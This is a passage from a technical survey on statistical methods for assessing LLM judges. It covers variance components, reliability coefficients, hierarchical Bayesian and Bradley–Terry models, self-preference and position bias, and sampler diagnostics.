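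Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, but took nine times as many judge calls. Using three judges, five wordings and eight runs reduced it by only a further 5%, and took 120 times the original number of calls.

Adding samples doesn't remove a judge's severity from an average, and it can make the result look more certain than it is. Messing simulated this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. A 95% interval from one judge and one wording should contain the average over all judges and wordings 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that judge's result.

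*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on MT-Bench. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 80 questions and judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the score variance was 0.34 among judges and about 1.27 from all other sources combined. Averaging over 80 questions divides the 1.27 by 80, giving 0.016, but leaves the 0.34 unchanged. Differences among judges therefore make up about 95% of the error variance in one judge's average score.

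The paper proposes rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. Differences in their average severity then cancel, with no more judge calls than using one judge throughout. With five calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge and 20% of the time with rotation. Having all five judges score one answer per question gave 27%, because it covered fewer answers. Rotation works for a system's average but not for individual samples, since a sample scored by a strict judge still receives a low score.

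The best way to divide a budget depends on the models and the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the standard deviation of a sample's scores was two to four times as large across three judges as across ten runs of one judge. Run noise was much greater for the small models in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where a single score had a reliability of .58 for GPT-4o-mini and .77 for GPT-4.1-mini. A small crossed pilot, with several judges, several wordings and at least two runs, can estimate how much each source contributes, but the estimates are rough when there are few judges, wordings or runs. With only three judges, Kishore estimated the variance in judge severity at 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14.

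### Judging an essay or judging its writer

Exam boards use essays to estimate how well a student writes, but a student may do well on one task and badly on the next, so tasks are another source of error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses 120 texts by 30 students, who each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese for an Advanced Placement exam. Two trained people and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked every text.

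With two tasks of each type and two raters, relative reliability was .81 for human raters and .71 for the models. The models differed less than the human raters in average severity, but they disagreed more about which students were better. This is the opposite of Sunkavalli's most striking result, perhaps because Song and colleagues gave the models graded examples for each task.

Scores look much more reliable when the task is held fixed. For emails, the average correlation between two models marking the same task was .65. When Song and colleagues counted differences between tasks as error, the reliability of one mark on one email fell to .29. For human markers, it fell from .85 to .54. The lower figures apply when the mark is used to draw conclusions about the student rather than just to score that email.

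One person and two models gave more reliable scores than three models, but adding a rater did not always help. For emails, one person and one model did better than one person and two models. Song and colleagues gave every rater equal weight, so the second model reduced the person's share of the score from a half to a third. The study used 30 students and older models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the effect of the weights would.

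### Coefficients that do not isolate the judge

Some classical reliability coefficients need only one set of scores from one judge, so they are easy to report. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that they can reveal very little about the judge. Its experiment used 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain. The answers were constructed for the test, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable.

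KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have produced almost the same value, so 0.52 does not indicate a poor judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

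Two other coefficients look like the probability of a correct pass or fail decision. With a pass mark of five facts out of ten, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the usable answers:

| Measure at a pass mark of five | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct decisions | .928 | 1.000 |
| Φ(λ) | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |

Φ(λ) adapts the dependability coefficient to a pass mark. It compares squared distances from the mark, so it isn't the probability that a pass/fail decision is correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer possible checklist and concerns whether an answer would pass on that whole checklist. Both measures are lower for a perfect judge than for the real judge.

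To learn about the judge, an analyst needs either correct answers or scores from a design that varies the judge or its prompt. Using correct answers, the paper found that the judge accepted 10.4% of missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which no reliability coefficient had revealed. A design that varies the prompt needs more than a few wordings. In simulated studies of a judge that always gave the same scores under a given wording, using three wordings produced absolute reliabilities from .67 to .99 in the middle 90% of studies.

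Even in a well-designed study, reliability is a ratio that depends on how much the samples vary in quality. The paper makes this objection to Choi and colleagues, who treated a marginal reliability below 0.70 as a sign that a model cannot serve as a judge. With Sunkavalli's variance components, halving the variance in essay quality would lower absolute reliability for one judge and one run from .60 to .43, even though the judges made the same errors. The standard error of a single score would remain about 98 points.

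## Hierarchical Bayesian models and how they are fitted

A variance decomposition estimates how much judges differ as a group, and a many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each one is. A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate both in one fit. It also treats scores as ordered categories, handles missing ratings and gives the uncertainty of every estimate. Dubois and colleagues build such models in stages, adding a term for each new question about a judge. All of their examples use simulated data, so the results aren't findings about real judges.

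### From one grader to groups of graders

In the first example, a human expert and a judge both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The position of a score on the latent scale depends only on who gave it:

position = β₀ + β₁x

Here x is +1 for the judge and −1 for the expert, so β₀ is the average of the two graders' positions and β₁ is half the gap between them. The ordered-logistic formula described earlier converts each grader's position into a probability for each score. In the simulated data, the judge was stricter, and the 95% credible interval for the gap excluded zero.

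The simpler alternative is to treat the scores as plain numbers and compare averages. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and that collecting more data does not correct the error.

A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest ignoring effects within 0.18 logits of zero, a range that changes the odds of a higher score by at most 20%. If the whole credible interval lies inside that range, the graders are practically equivalent. An analyst should apply the range to the full gap, 2β₁, because a β₁ of 0.18 means the graders are 0.36 logits apart.

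Next, suppose the 100 answers come from two systems, A and B, with 50 from each. A second term, β₂, represents the difference between the systems. A single fit then estimates both which system is better and how strict the judge is, so the researcher doesn't need a separate study to check the judge.

The third model tests for self-preference. It includes a second judge, so that judge A is from the same model family as system A, and judge B from the same family as system B. It also adds a term for every pairing of a grader and a system. The following made-up positions illustrate what these terms can detect:

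| Grader | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Judge A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Judge A puts system A 0.8 logits ahead, but the expert also puts it ahead by 0.5, so only the remaining 0.3 suggests self-preference. Judge B puts system A 0.2 ahead, which is 0.3 less than the expert does and suggests that judge B favours its own family by that amount. Without the expert, the analyst would know only that the two judges' gaps differ by 0.6, not how much of the difference came from each judge.

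Dubois and colleagues look for self-preference by comparing judge A's pairing term for system A with its pairing term for system B. This is risky because their model doesn't force the pairing terms to average zero for each system, so the terms can absorb part of system A's real advantage. Comparing different graders' gaps, as in the table, avoids the problem. The credible intervals partly overlapped in the simulated example, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that firm evidence of self-preference would need more data.

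With several people and several judges, a separate effect for each grader becomes hard to interpret. The fourth model therefore draws the effects from two groups:

grader effect ~ Normal(group mean, group standard deviation)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". People and judges each have their own mean and standard deviation. The difference between the means estimates how much stricter judges are than people on average, and the individual effects identify unusually strict or lenient graders. The group model predicted the scores about as well as a model without groups, as expected, because the simulation had no group structure. In such cases Dubois and colleagues recommend the simpler model, unless there is a theoretical reason for the groups or they make the results easier to interpret.

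### Telling noise from consistent severity

A low value of Krippendorff's alpha can mean that graders disagree at random, or that some are consistently stricter than others. Dubois and colleagues separate the two explanations as follows:

1. Fit a model with effects for graders, systems and questions, and for each pairing of a grader and a question.
2. Simulate scores from the fitted model many times and compute alpha for each simulated set. This gives a range of plausible values in place of a single figure.
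3. Subtract each grader's overall effect from the positions, simulate the scores again and recompute alpha.

If alpha rises sharply in the third step, most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity; if it hardly changes, the graders disagree for other reasons. For the two judges in the first section whose scores were always one point apart, removing the gap would raise alpha from 0.65 to 1. In the simulated example, the adjustment raised alpha substantially from below zero. The pairings of graders and questions had little effect, so differences in severity explained most of the disagreement.

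However, this version of the test can underestimate how well the graders agree. In the example, each system answers each of four questions 25 times. The model has no term for an individual answer, so it treats all the differences among those 25 answers as noise. If every grader recognised the best of the 25, the simulated scores would not reproduce that agreement, and the adjusted alpha would be too low. Adding an effect for each answer solves this.

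### A full model for a panel of judges

Suppose several judges score a set of samples from 1 to 5 under several prompt variants. For sample i, judge j and prompt variant p, a model with all the main effects is:

position = θᵢ − sⱼ + vₚ + bⱼₚ + dᵢⱼ

log-odds of scoring at least k = position − cₖ

The terms and their priors are listed below. The second number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation.

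- θᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_sample) is the latent quality of the sample.
- sⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ_judge) is the severity of the judge.
- vₚ ~ Normal(0, σ_prompt) is the effect of the prompt variant.
- bⱼₚ ~ Normal(0, σ_judge×prompt) is the judge's own additional response to that variant.
- dᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ_judge×sample) is the judge-by-sample disagreement.
- c₂ to c₅ ~ Normal(0, 2), in rising order, are the cutpoints.
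- Each σ ~ HalfNormal(1), the positive half of a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability below 1.96.

The squares of the five σ values are variance components on the logit scale. The noise in the logistic formula covers all remaining variation, and its fixed standard deviation of 1.81 sets the unit of the scale. All judges have the same discrimination in this model. To let discrimination vary, an analyst can multiply θ by a slope for each judge, written as an exponential to keep it positive. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses such a slope in a model of judges that choose between two answers.

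Suppose a good sample has θ = 1 and the cutpoint for a 4 is also 1. An average judge with an average prompt gives it at least a 4 with probability .50. Then suppose a judge with a severity of 0.5 uses a prompt that lowers all scores by 0.2 and this judge's scores by another 0.1. The judge also marks this sample down by 0.4. The sample's position is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the probability of at least a 4 falls to .23.

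If four judges each score 200 samples once under three variants, the model has 2,400 scores from which to estimate 1,028 unknowns. Of these, 800 are judge-by-sample terms, each informed directly by only three scores, so separate estimates would be mostly noise. The model can estimate these terms only because the prior treats them as draws from one distribution, and the model learns the spread of that distribution from all 800 together.

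If a judge repeats its scores exactly when rerun, the analyst should keep one run for each combination of judge, sample and prompt, or add a term for each combination. The model also leaves out the sample-by-prompt term that Kishore includes, which an analyst should add if they suspect that a prompt's wording favours certain samples.

### Partial pooling

Suppose a judge appears to be 1 logit stricter than the panel's average. An analyst could accept that figure, which is called no pooling, or assume that all judges are equally strict, which is called complete pooling. A hierarchical model chooses a point in between, depending on how much data the judge has and how much judges usually differ. If the judge has rated n samples of known quality, a Gaussian approximation gives:

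share of the deviation kept = σ_judge² / (σ_judge² + 3.29/n)

The 3.29 is the variance of the logistic noise in one rating. If σ_judge is 0.5, the model keeps 0.25/(0.25 + 0.329), or about 43%, of the deviation after 10 ratings and 88% after 100, so its estimates for the judge above would be 0.43 and 0.88 logits, respectively.

| Standard deviation between judges | Share kept after 10 ratings | Share kept after 100 ratings |
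|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 88% |
| 1 | 75% | 97% |

This is Kelley's rule for exam marks, except that the model estimates σ_judge along with the other parameters. If the judges in a panel have similar averages, the model estimates a small σ_judge and shrinks outlying estimates more strongly. The approximation is good when there are five possible scores and judges use them about equally often. Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information, so the shares for a σ_judge of 0.5 would be at most 38% and 86%.

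Pooling is most useful when each group has little data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) considers a judge that applies several rubrics, one of which has only five human-rated samples. Five samples barely constrain the intercept and slope relating the judge's scores to the human scores for that rubric, so the paper treats them as draws from distributions shared by all the rubrics.

Pooling biases the estimates for real outliers toward the group mean. If a judge really is 1 logit stricter than the others, an estimate of 0.43 after 10 ratings corrects for less than half of its severity. Pooling reduces the average error over many judges, but it can increase the error for an unusual one.

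Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one judge to be stricter than another or two judges to be alike. This is doubtful for a panel such as Sunkavalli's, in which half of the 12 judges were versions of Claude. One remedy is to group the judges by developer, much as Dubois and colleagues group people and judges. With only a few developers, however, estimates of how much developers differ will be rough.

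### How the sampler works

The posterior for the full model is a distribution over more than 1,000 unknowns, and no formula gives its means or intervals, so software draws many sets of values from it. The average of the draws for a judge's severity estimates its posterior mean, and the middle 95% of them gives a 95% credible interval. The same draws provide intervals for anything calculated from the unknowns, such as the gap between two judges or the probability that one sample is better than another.

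A simple sampler makes small random changes to the values and tends to keep those that raise the posterior probability. With a thousand unknowns, it explores very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a smooth surface, where low ground means high probability. The computer pushes the ball in a random direction and calculates its path in small steps. The ball can travel far without leaving the region of plausible values.

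It is hard to decide how long the ball should roll. A short path wastes the method's advantage, and a long one may curve back to its starting point. Hoffman and Gelman solved this in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011). Their sampler, NUTS, extends the path forward and backward until the two ends start to approach each other, then picks a point along it as the next draw.

Choi and colleagues fitted the graded response model with NUTS, using the Python packages PyMC and NumPyro. They ran four chains, which are separate sequences of draws from different starting values. In each chain, the sampler used 1,000 warm-up iterations to tune its step size and estimate the rough scale of each unknown. They discarded the warm-up draws and kept the next 1,000 from each chain, for a total of 4,000.

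Choi and colleagues also raised the target acceptance rate from the default of 0.8 to 0.95. Moving in steps introduces small errors into the calculated path, and the sampler corrects for them by sometimes rejecting points. A higher target makes the steps smaller, which reduces the errors but requires more computation. They chose it because thresholds that must stay in order can make the posterior hard to explore.

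### Signs of a failed fit

A divergence is a warning that the calculated path has gone badly wrong, usually because the surface curves too sharply for the step size. Even a few divergences can mean that the draws are missing part of the posterior. Hierarchical models are prone to divergences. When σ_judge is large, the severities can vary widely, but when it is close to zero, they must all be close to zero too. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, and steps that suit the wide end are too big for the narrow end.

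Smaller steps sometimes help, but rewriting the model often works better. In place of drawing sⱼ from Normal(0, σ_judge), the analyst can write:

sⱼ = σ_judge × zⱼ, with zⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1)

This is called a non-centred parameterisation. It describes the same model, but the prior for z does not narrow when σ_judge is small, which removes most of the funnel. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for complex models and gives four checks on the sampler: divergences, R-hat, effective sample size and plots of the draws.

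R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it should be very close to 1. Suppose the draws for one judge's severity have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every chain, but three chains centre on 0.3 and the fourth on 0.5. R-hat is about 1.4, and the analyst should not use the draws, because at least one chain has not covered the whole posterior. A plot of each chain's values over time should also show the chains overlapping with no visible drift, a pattern Luettgau and colleagues call a hairy caterpillar.

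Neighbouring draws in a chain resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision. If a severity has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2 and an effective sample size of 400, the sampler's error in the mean is 0.2/√400, or 0.01. Luettgau and colleagues ask for an effective sample size at least equal to the number of draws in one chain, which would be 1,000 with Choi and colleagues' settings.

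Passing all of these checks means that the draws probably represent the posterior. It doesn't mean that the model describes the judges well.

### Checking the model itself

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new scores from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. The comparison should cover features that matter for the study, such as how often each judge uses each score. If a judge gives 3s and 5s but almost never a 4, a model with one set of cutpoints for all judges will predict too many 4s for that judge. Giving the judge its own cutpoints corrects this.

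Another useful check is to compare how often repeated runs agree with how often the model predicts they will. Under the original prompt in the graded response example, the model predicts that two independent runs will give an average sample the same score about 32% of the time. If the real runs match 99% of the time, the noise is not independent between runs, and the credible intervals for θ are too narrow.

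Leave-one-out comparison measures how well a model predicts a score that was left out of the fit. Refitting the model without each score in turn would take too long, so software approximates the result from a single fit. A diagnostic called Pareto-k flags the scores for which the approximation is unreliable, often because they have an unusually strong influence on the fit. Choi and colleagues calculate both the approximation and the diagnostic. Dubois and colleagues also use WAIC, which serves a similar purpose. They report it on a scale where higher is better, the reverse of the scale in the smell-rating study described earlier.

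Cross-validation usually leaves out one score at a time, so the model is still fitted to other scores from the same judge and for the same sample. To estimate how well the model would predict a new judge's scores, a researcher should leave out all of one judge's scores together. Either way, a term can improve prediction even if its effect is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues therefore use cross-validation to choose a model, then look at the size and uncertainty of the effect.

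The analyst can also test whether the model recovers known values by choosing values for all the unknowns, simulating scores from them with the planned numbers of judges, prompts and samples, and fitting the model to those scores. If the chosen values are drawn from the priors, the 95% intervals should contain them about 95% of the time over many repetitions. Running this test before collecting data can show, for example, that three prompt variants are too few to estimate σ_prompt usefully.

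But the simulation has the same assumptions as the model, so it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Leave-one-out comparison and posterior predictive checks on the judges' scores cannot reveal it either, because a model whose estimate of latent quality includes the error still predicts those scores well.

### What the data cannot determine

As in the graded response model, positions and cutpoints can shift together without changing any prediction, so the data cannot determine an intercept. The full model above avoids this problem because it has no intercept. Dubois and colleagues keep the intercept and give the first cutpoint a prior with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, which largely determines the absolute values of their cutpoints. The gaps between cutpoints come from the data, although the prior favours gaps of about 0.9 logits. In the simulated example,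 the gaps ranged from 0.62 to 1.82. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a rubric may need extra categories where the gaps are widest.

Similarly, making every judge 1 logit stricter and every sample 1 logit better leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because θ − s stays the same. The priors centre both severity and quality on zero, but the average severity of four judges could easily be a few tenths of a logit away from zero. This uncertainty widens the interval for each judge's severity, but the differences between judges can still be estimated precisely. It is therefore better to report differences, such as judge A being 0.4 logits stricter than judge B, than a separate severity for each judge.

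The spread among judges is identifiable in principle, but a small panel gives only an imprecise estimate of it. If four judges' severities were known exactly and had an observed standard deviation of 0.5, a 95% confidence interval for σ_judge would still run from about 0.28 to 1.86. With 12 judges, it would run from about 0.35 to 0.85. Thousands of additional samples would not narrow either interval, because the number of judges limits the precision.

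With so few judges, the prior for σ_judge strongly affects its estimate. In the same four-judge example, the most probable value of σ_judge is 0.48 with a HalfNormal(1) prior and 0.27 with a HalfNormal(0.1) prior. A fifth judge with only 10 ratings would keep about 41% of its observed deviation under the first value and only 18% under the second.

Published priors differ by more than this. Dubois and colleagues' prior for the spread of graders within a group has a median of 1 logit. Luettgau and colleagues often use HalfNormal(0.1), which has a median of only 0.07, for the spread between models or subject areas. Both papers describe their priors as weakly or mildly informative, but 0.1 is restrictive on this scale. The nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study had severities more than 1 logit apart.

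In an example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 1.78 logits. The prior put 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below 0.2, but the 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions provided enough data to outweigh it. With the same percentages but only 20 questions of each type, a Gaussian approximation suggests that the hierarchical model would shrink the gap by more than 90% and estimate almost equal accuracy in the two areas. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for data sets this small, so users should check what the priors imply before relying on it.

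A prior predictive check tests the priors by simulating scores from them alone. If the simulated judges are all nearly identical, or nearly all their scores are 1s and 5s, the priors are unreasonable. Analysts should also refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior for each σ. If the conclusion changes, the panel is too small to support it.

Frequentist methods do not require a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats package, uses them for this kind of analysis, but acknowledges that one of its own recommended confidence intervals counts as evidence for Bayesian methods. The interval for four judges above is wide even though it uses no prior, so a frequentist analysis would not remove the underlying difficulty.

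### HiBayES and the NIST report

HiBayES is also an open-source package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical Bayesian models with NUTS and includes the judge models of Dubois and colleagues. The *HiBayES* paper is about evaluations in which an answer is right or wrong. One example uses GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. On most tasks the agents succeeded in all of their attempts or none, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. This model predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. A similar problem arises with a judge that almost always repeats its verdict.

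Two systems are not necessarily equivalent when one's credible interval lies wholly inside the other's, although Luettgau and colleagues treat them as equivalent in that case. The wider interval may contain the narrower one simply because it comes from less data. For example, if judge A's severity has an interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and judge B's has one from −1.2 to 1.2 after a handful of ratings, B might be much stricter or much more lenient than A. The analyst should instead calculate the posterior for the difference and check whether it falls inside a range chosen in advance, as Dubois and colleagues suggest.

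*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper presented at ICML 2026, supports the general approach. It compared hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could make systems appear to differ when they don't. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate, because a very narrow prior would also produce it.

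The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published guidance on such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions that could have been in it. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they depend on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

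Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, the same broad family as the models in this section, with question difficulties drawn from a common distribution. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, states that the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals, provided that the models' assumptions held. Mixed models can also reveal patterns that an average hides. The language models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

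NIST mainly recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model, state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, and disclose their assumptions. It describes mixed models as one promising approach but does not require them or prescribe priors. The three benchmarks have answer keys, so judge severity does not affect the results. For scores from judges, the same advice would include stating whether the panel is fixed or represents a wider class of judges, the choice that Kishore describes. A hierarchical model can handle either case with the same draws. The analyst uses the estimated severities for the panel in the study, and draws a severity from Normal(0, σ_judge) for a new judge. With three or four judges, the results for a new judge will be much less certain.

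## Models for judges that compare two responses

The models so far are for judges that score one sample at a time. A judge can instead read two samples and choose the better one. A strict judge marks both down by the same amount, so its severity cancels:

(θ_A − s) − (θ_B − s) = θ_A − θ_B

The overall effect of a prompt's wording cancels in the same way. But comparisons don't measure absolute quality. Two poor summaries can produce the same verdicts as two excellent ones, so comparisons alone can't show whether either summary deserves to pass. Judges can still differ in discrimination, and they can favour particular samples or whichever sample comes first.

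### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model for comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had described an equivalent one in 1929. Each sample has a latent quality q, and the log-odds that one beats another are the difference between their qualities:

log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B

This is Rasch's formula with a second sample in place of the exam question. When the two samples' q values differ by 1, the better sample wins 73% of the time. On leaderboards, q usually describes a whole system, and each comparison uses two systems' answers to the same question.

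The model can rank samples that no judge has compared directly. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both gaps in q are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. Ranking all the samples together requires a chain of comparisons connecting them. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so analysts usually set the average q to zero.

The model also requires all the samples to lie on one scale. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no values of q can reproduce its preferences. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's inconsistency by the share of triples that form such a cycle. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

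### Adding discrimination and position

Two more terms allow for a judge's discrimination, a, and its preference for the first position, b:

log-odds that A beats B = a(q_A − q_B) + b if A comes first, or − b if B comes first

Suppose A is better by 0.5, and the judge has a = 1 and b = 0.8.

| Order | Log-odds that A wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | .79 |
| B first | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | .43 |
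| Average of the two log-odds | 0.5 | .62 |

The better response usually loses when it comes second, but averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the true quality gap. The same position effect misleads a less discriminating judge more easily. With discrimination a = 0.5, the better response wins with probability .74 when it comes first and .37 when it comes second.

Running both orders for every pair doubles the number of judgements. An alternative is to judge each pair once, in a random order, and estimate b from all the pairs together. If system X always came first, though, the position effect could not be separated from X's quality.

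Qian and colleagues average the probabilities from the two orders, which is simpler but shrinks the estimated gap. In the example, the average probability is .61, which corresponds to a gap of 0.43. If b were 3, the method would give a gap of only 0.09. The better response still scores higher, but a judge with a strong position effect will seem worse at telling responses apart than it is.

Qian and colleagues show that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities that several judges assign to their possible verdicts is equivalent to averaging those probabilities first, so every judge has equal weight. Their model, BT-σ, divides the quality gap by a number estimated for each judge, which is the same as giving each judge its own discrimination parameter a. It ranked generated text better than averaging did, without using human labels. Judges with lower estimated discrimination also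 tended to produce more cycles.

### The judge-aware ranking framework

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, ICML, 2026) uses the same idea to rank systems from win-or-lose verdicts. It estimates a quality for each system and a discrimination for each judge, with confidence intervals for both. The estimates come from maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed verdicts most probable.

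In one panel of judges, the estimated discrimination was 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model. If two systems differ in quality by 0.5, the first judge has an 85% chance of choosing the better one under the model, and the second has a 51% chance. When a verdict from each judge is equally probable under the model, the first judge's verdict influences the quality estimates about 76 times as strongly.

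The data determine these values under four conditions:

- At least two systems differ in quality. If all were equal, every judge would choose at random whatever its discrimination.
- The analyst fixes the scale, as in the graded response model. Xu and colleagues make the qualities average zero and the discriminations multiply to one.
- Every discrimination is positive. Otherwise the whole ranking could be reversed by changing the sign of every discrimination.
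- Every judge has some chance of comparing every pair. The proofs assume this, although in practice Xu and colleagues check only that the comparisons connect all the systems.

These conditions make the estimates unique but don't make q a measure of true quality. Xu and colleagues state that discrimination is relative to the ranking the model has learned, not to objective correctness. A judge that notices errors the others miss could therefore get a low weight. The model also assumes that judges make independent errors. It has no position term; instead, the judging prompt tells the judges to avoid position bias.

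On Chatbot Arena, the judge-aware (weighted) and unweighted rankings both correlated very highly with a ranking from human votes, at .9955 and .9699 respectively. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third to first, but this is weak evidence for weighting because the weighted scores of GPT-4 (0.728) and Claude-v1 (0.725) were very close, with almost identical confidence intervals.

A second test used six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from .83 to .92. However, the reference came from the same weighted model fitted to all the data, so the test favoured weighting.

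In simulations, the weighted model's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The unweighted model's intervals contained it less often, and coverage fell further with more comparisons because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. This test also favored the weighted model, because the simulated data came from that model.

Xu and colleagues' simulations are better evidence for the method than their comparison of interval widths on real data. In a new dataset of 45 systems, they report an average width of 0.185 for the weighted model and 0.211 for the unweighted one, but the two models use different units. The weighted scores covered a range of 1.84 and the unweighted scores 2.21, so the weighted intervals were slightly wider relative to the range of scores.

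Larger panels of judges produced better rankings when there were plenty of comparisons. When comparisons were scarce, spreading them over more judges could make the ranking worse, because each judge contributed too few verdicts.

### When judges prefer different things

A single discrimination parameter can make a judge's preferences stronger or weaker, but it can't reverse one of them. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The judges are one coding expert and two generalists.

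| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The expert has a 62% chance of preferring A to B, and each generalist has a 15% chance. Pooling their verdicts gives A a 31% chance of winning, and collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The paper's model adds a term for each judge's remaining preferences, which must average zero across the panel. It assumes that a few underlying dimensions, such as coding expertise, explain most of these preferences. In the example, the model would show that the expert disagrees, but its consensus ranking would still put B first. To correct the ranking, someone would have to know that the expert was the judge to trust.

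The extra term improved predictions of verdicts left out of the fit. Compared with the model of Xu and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 58% to 65% on Chatbot Arena and from 70% to 76% on MT-Bench. These tests measure how well a model predicts the verdicts of LLM judges, not those of people. The model of Xu and colleagues did almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry on any of the four datasets. This is unsurprising, since a positive discrimination changes how confident a prediction is but not which system it favours, unless the ranking changes.

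A judge's discrimination may not carry over to other data. Xu and colleagues found similar values for most judges on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model answers. But GLM-4.5-Air had a discrimination near zero on their new dataset, while Yu and colleagues found that it followed the consensus unusually strongly on Chatbot Arena. Its disagreements with the consensus there were also unusually large.

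### A risk score for each panel verdict

Even if the overall ranking is right, the panel may be wrong about a particular pair. Ba, Mancenido and Pan, in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026), estimate which verdicts are most likely to be wrong. Their latent measurement model is:

log-odds that A wins = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

- q_i is the panel's preference for A over B in pair i, a single number in place of q_A − q_B.
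- a_j is judge j's discrimination.
- b_j is the judge's general tendency to choose A.
- δ_c is the effect that condition c has on the whole panel. A condition is a change such as swapping the order or using a stricter rubric.
- κ_jc is the judge's own departure from that shared effect.

"A" always means the response that originally came first, even after a swap. For the judge in the earlier example, b is 0.8 and the effect of swapping is −1.6, because A loses the bonus and B gains it. Suppose the panel's average swap effect is also −1.6. If another judge's swap effect is −2.4, that judge's κ is −0.8.

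Ba and colleagues fit the model to half of the pairs in a benchmark. For each new pair, they predict every judge's verdict from the other judges' answers, then calculate three signals:

- Preference uncertainty, U, is highest when the average predicted probability is close to .50.
- Cross-entropy, C, is high when the judges are unsure or when their probabilities differ from the predictions.
- Sensitivity, S, measures how much the condition effects would change the predicted probabilities.

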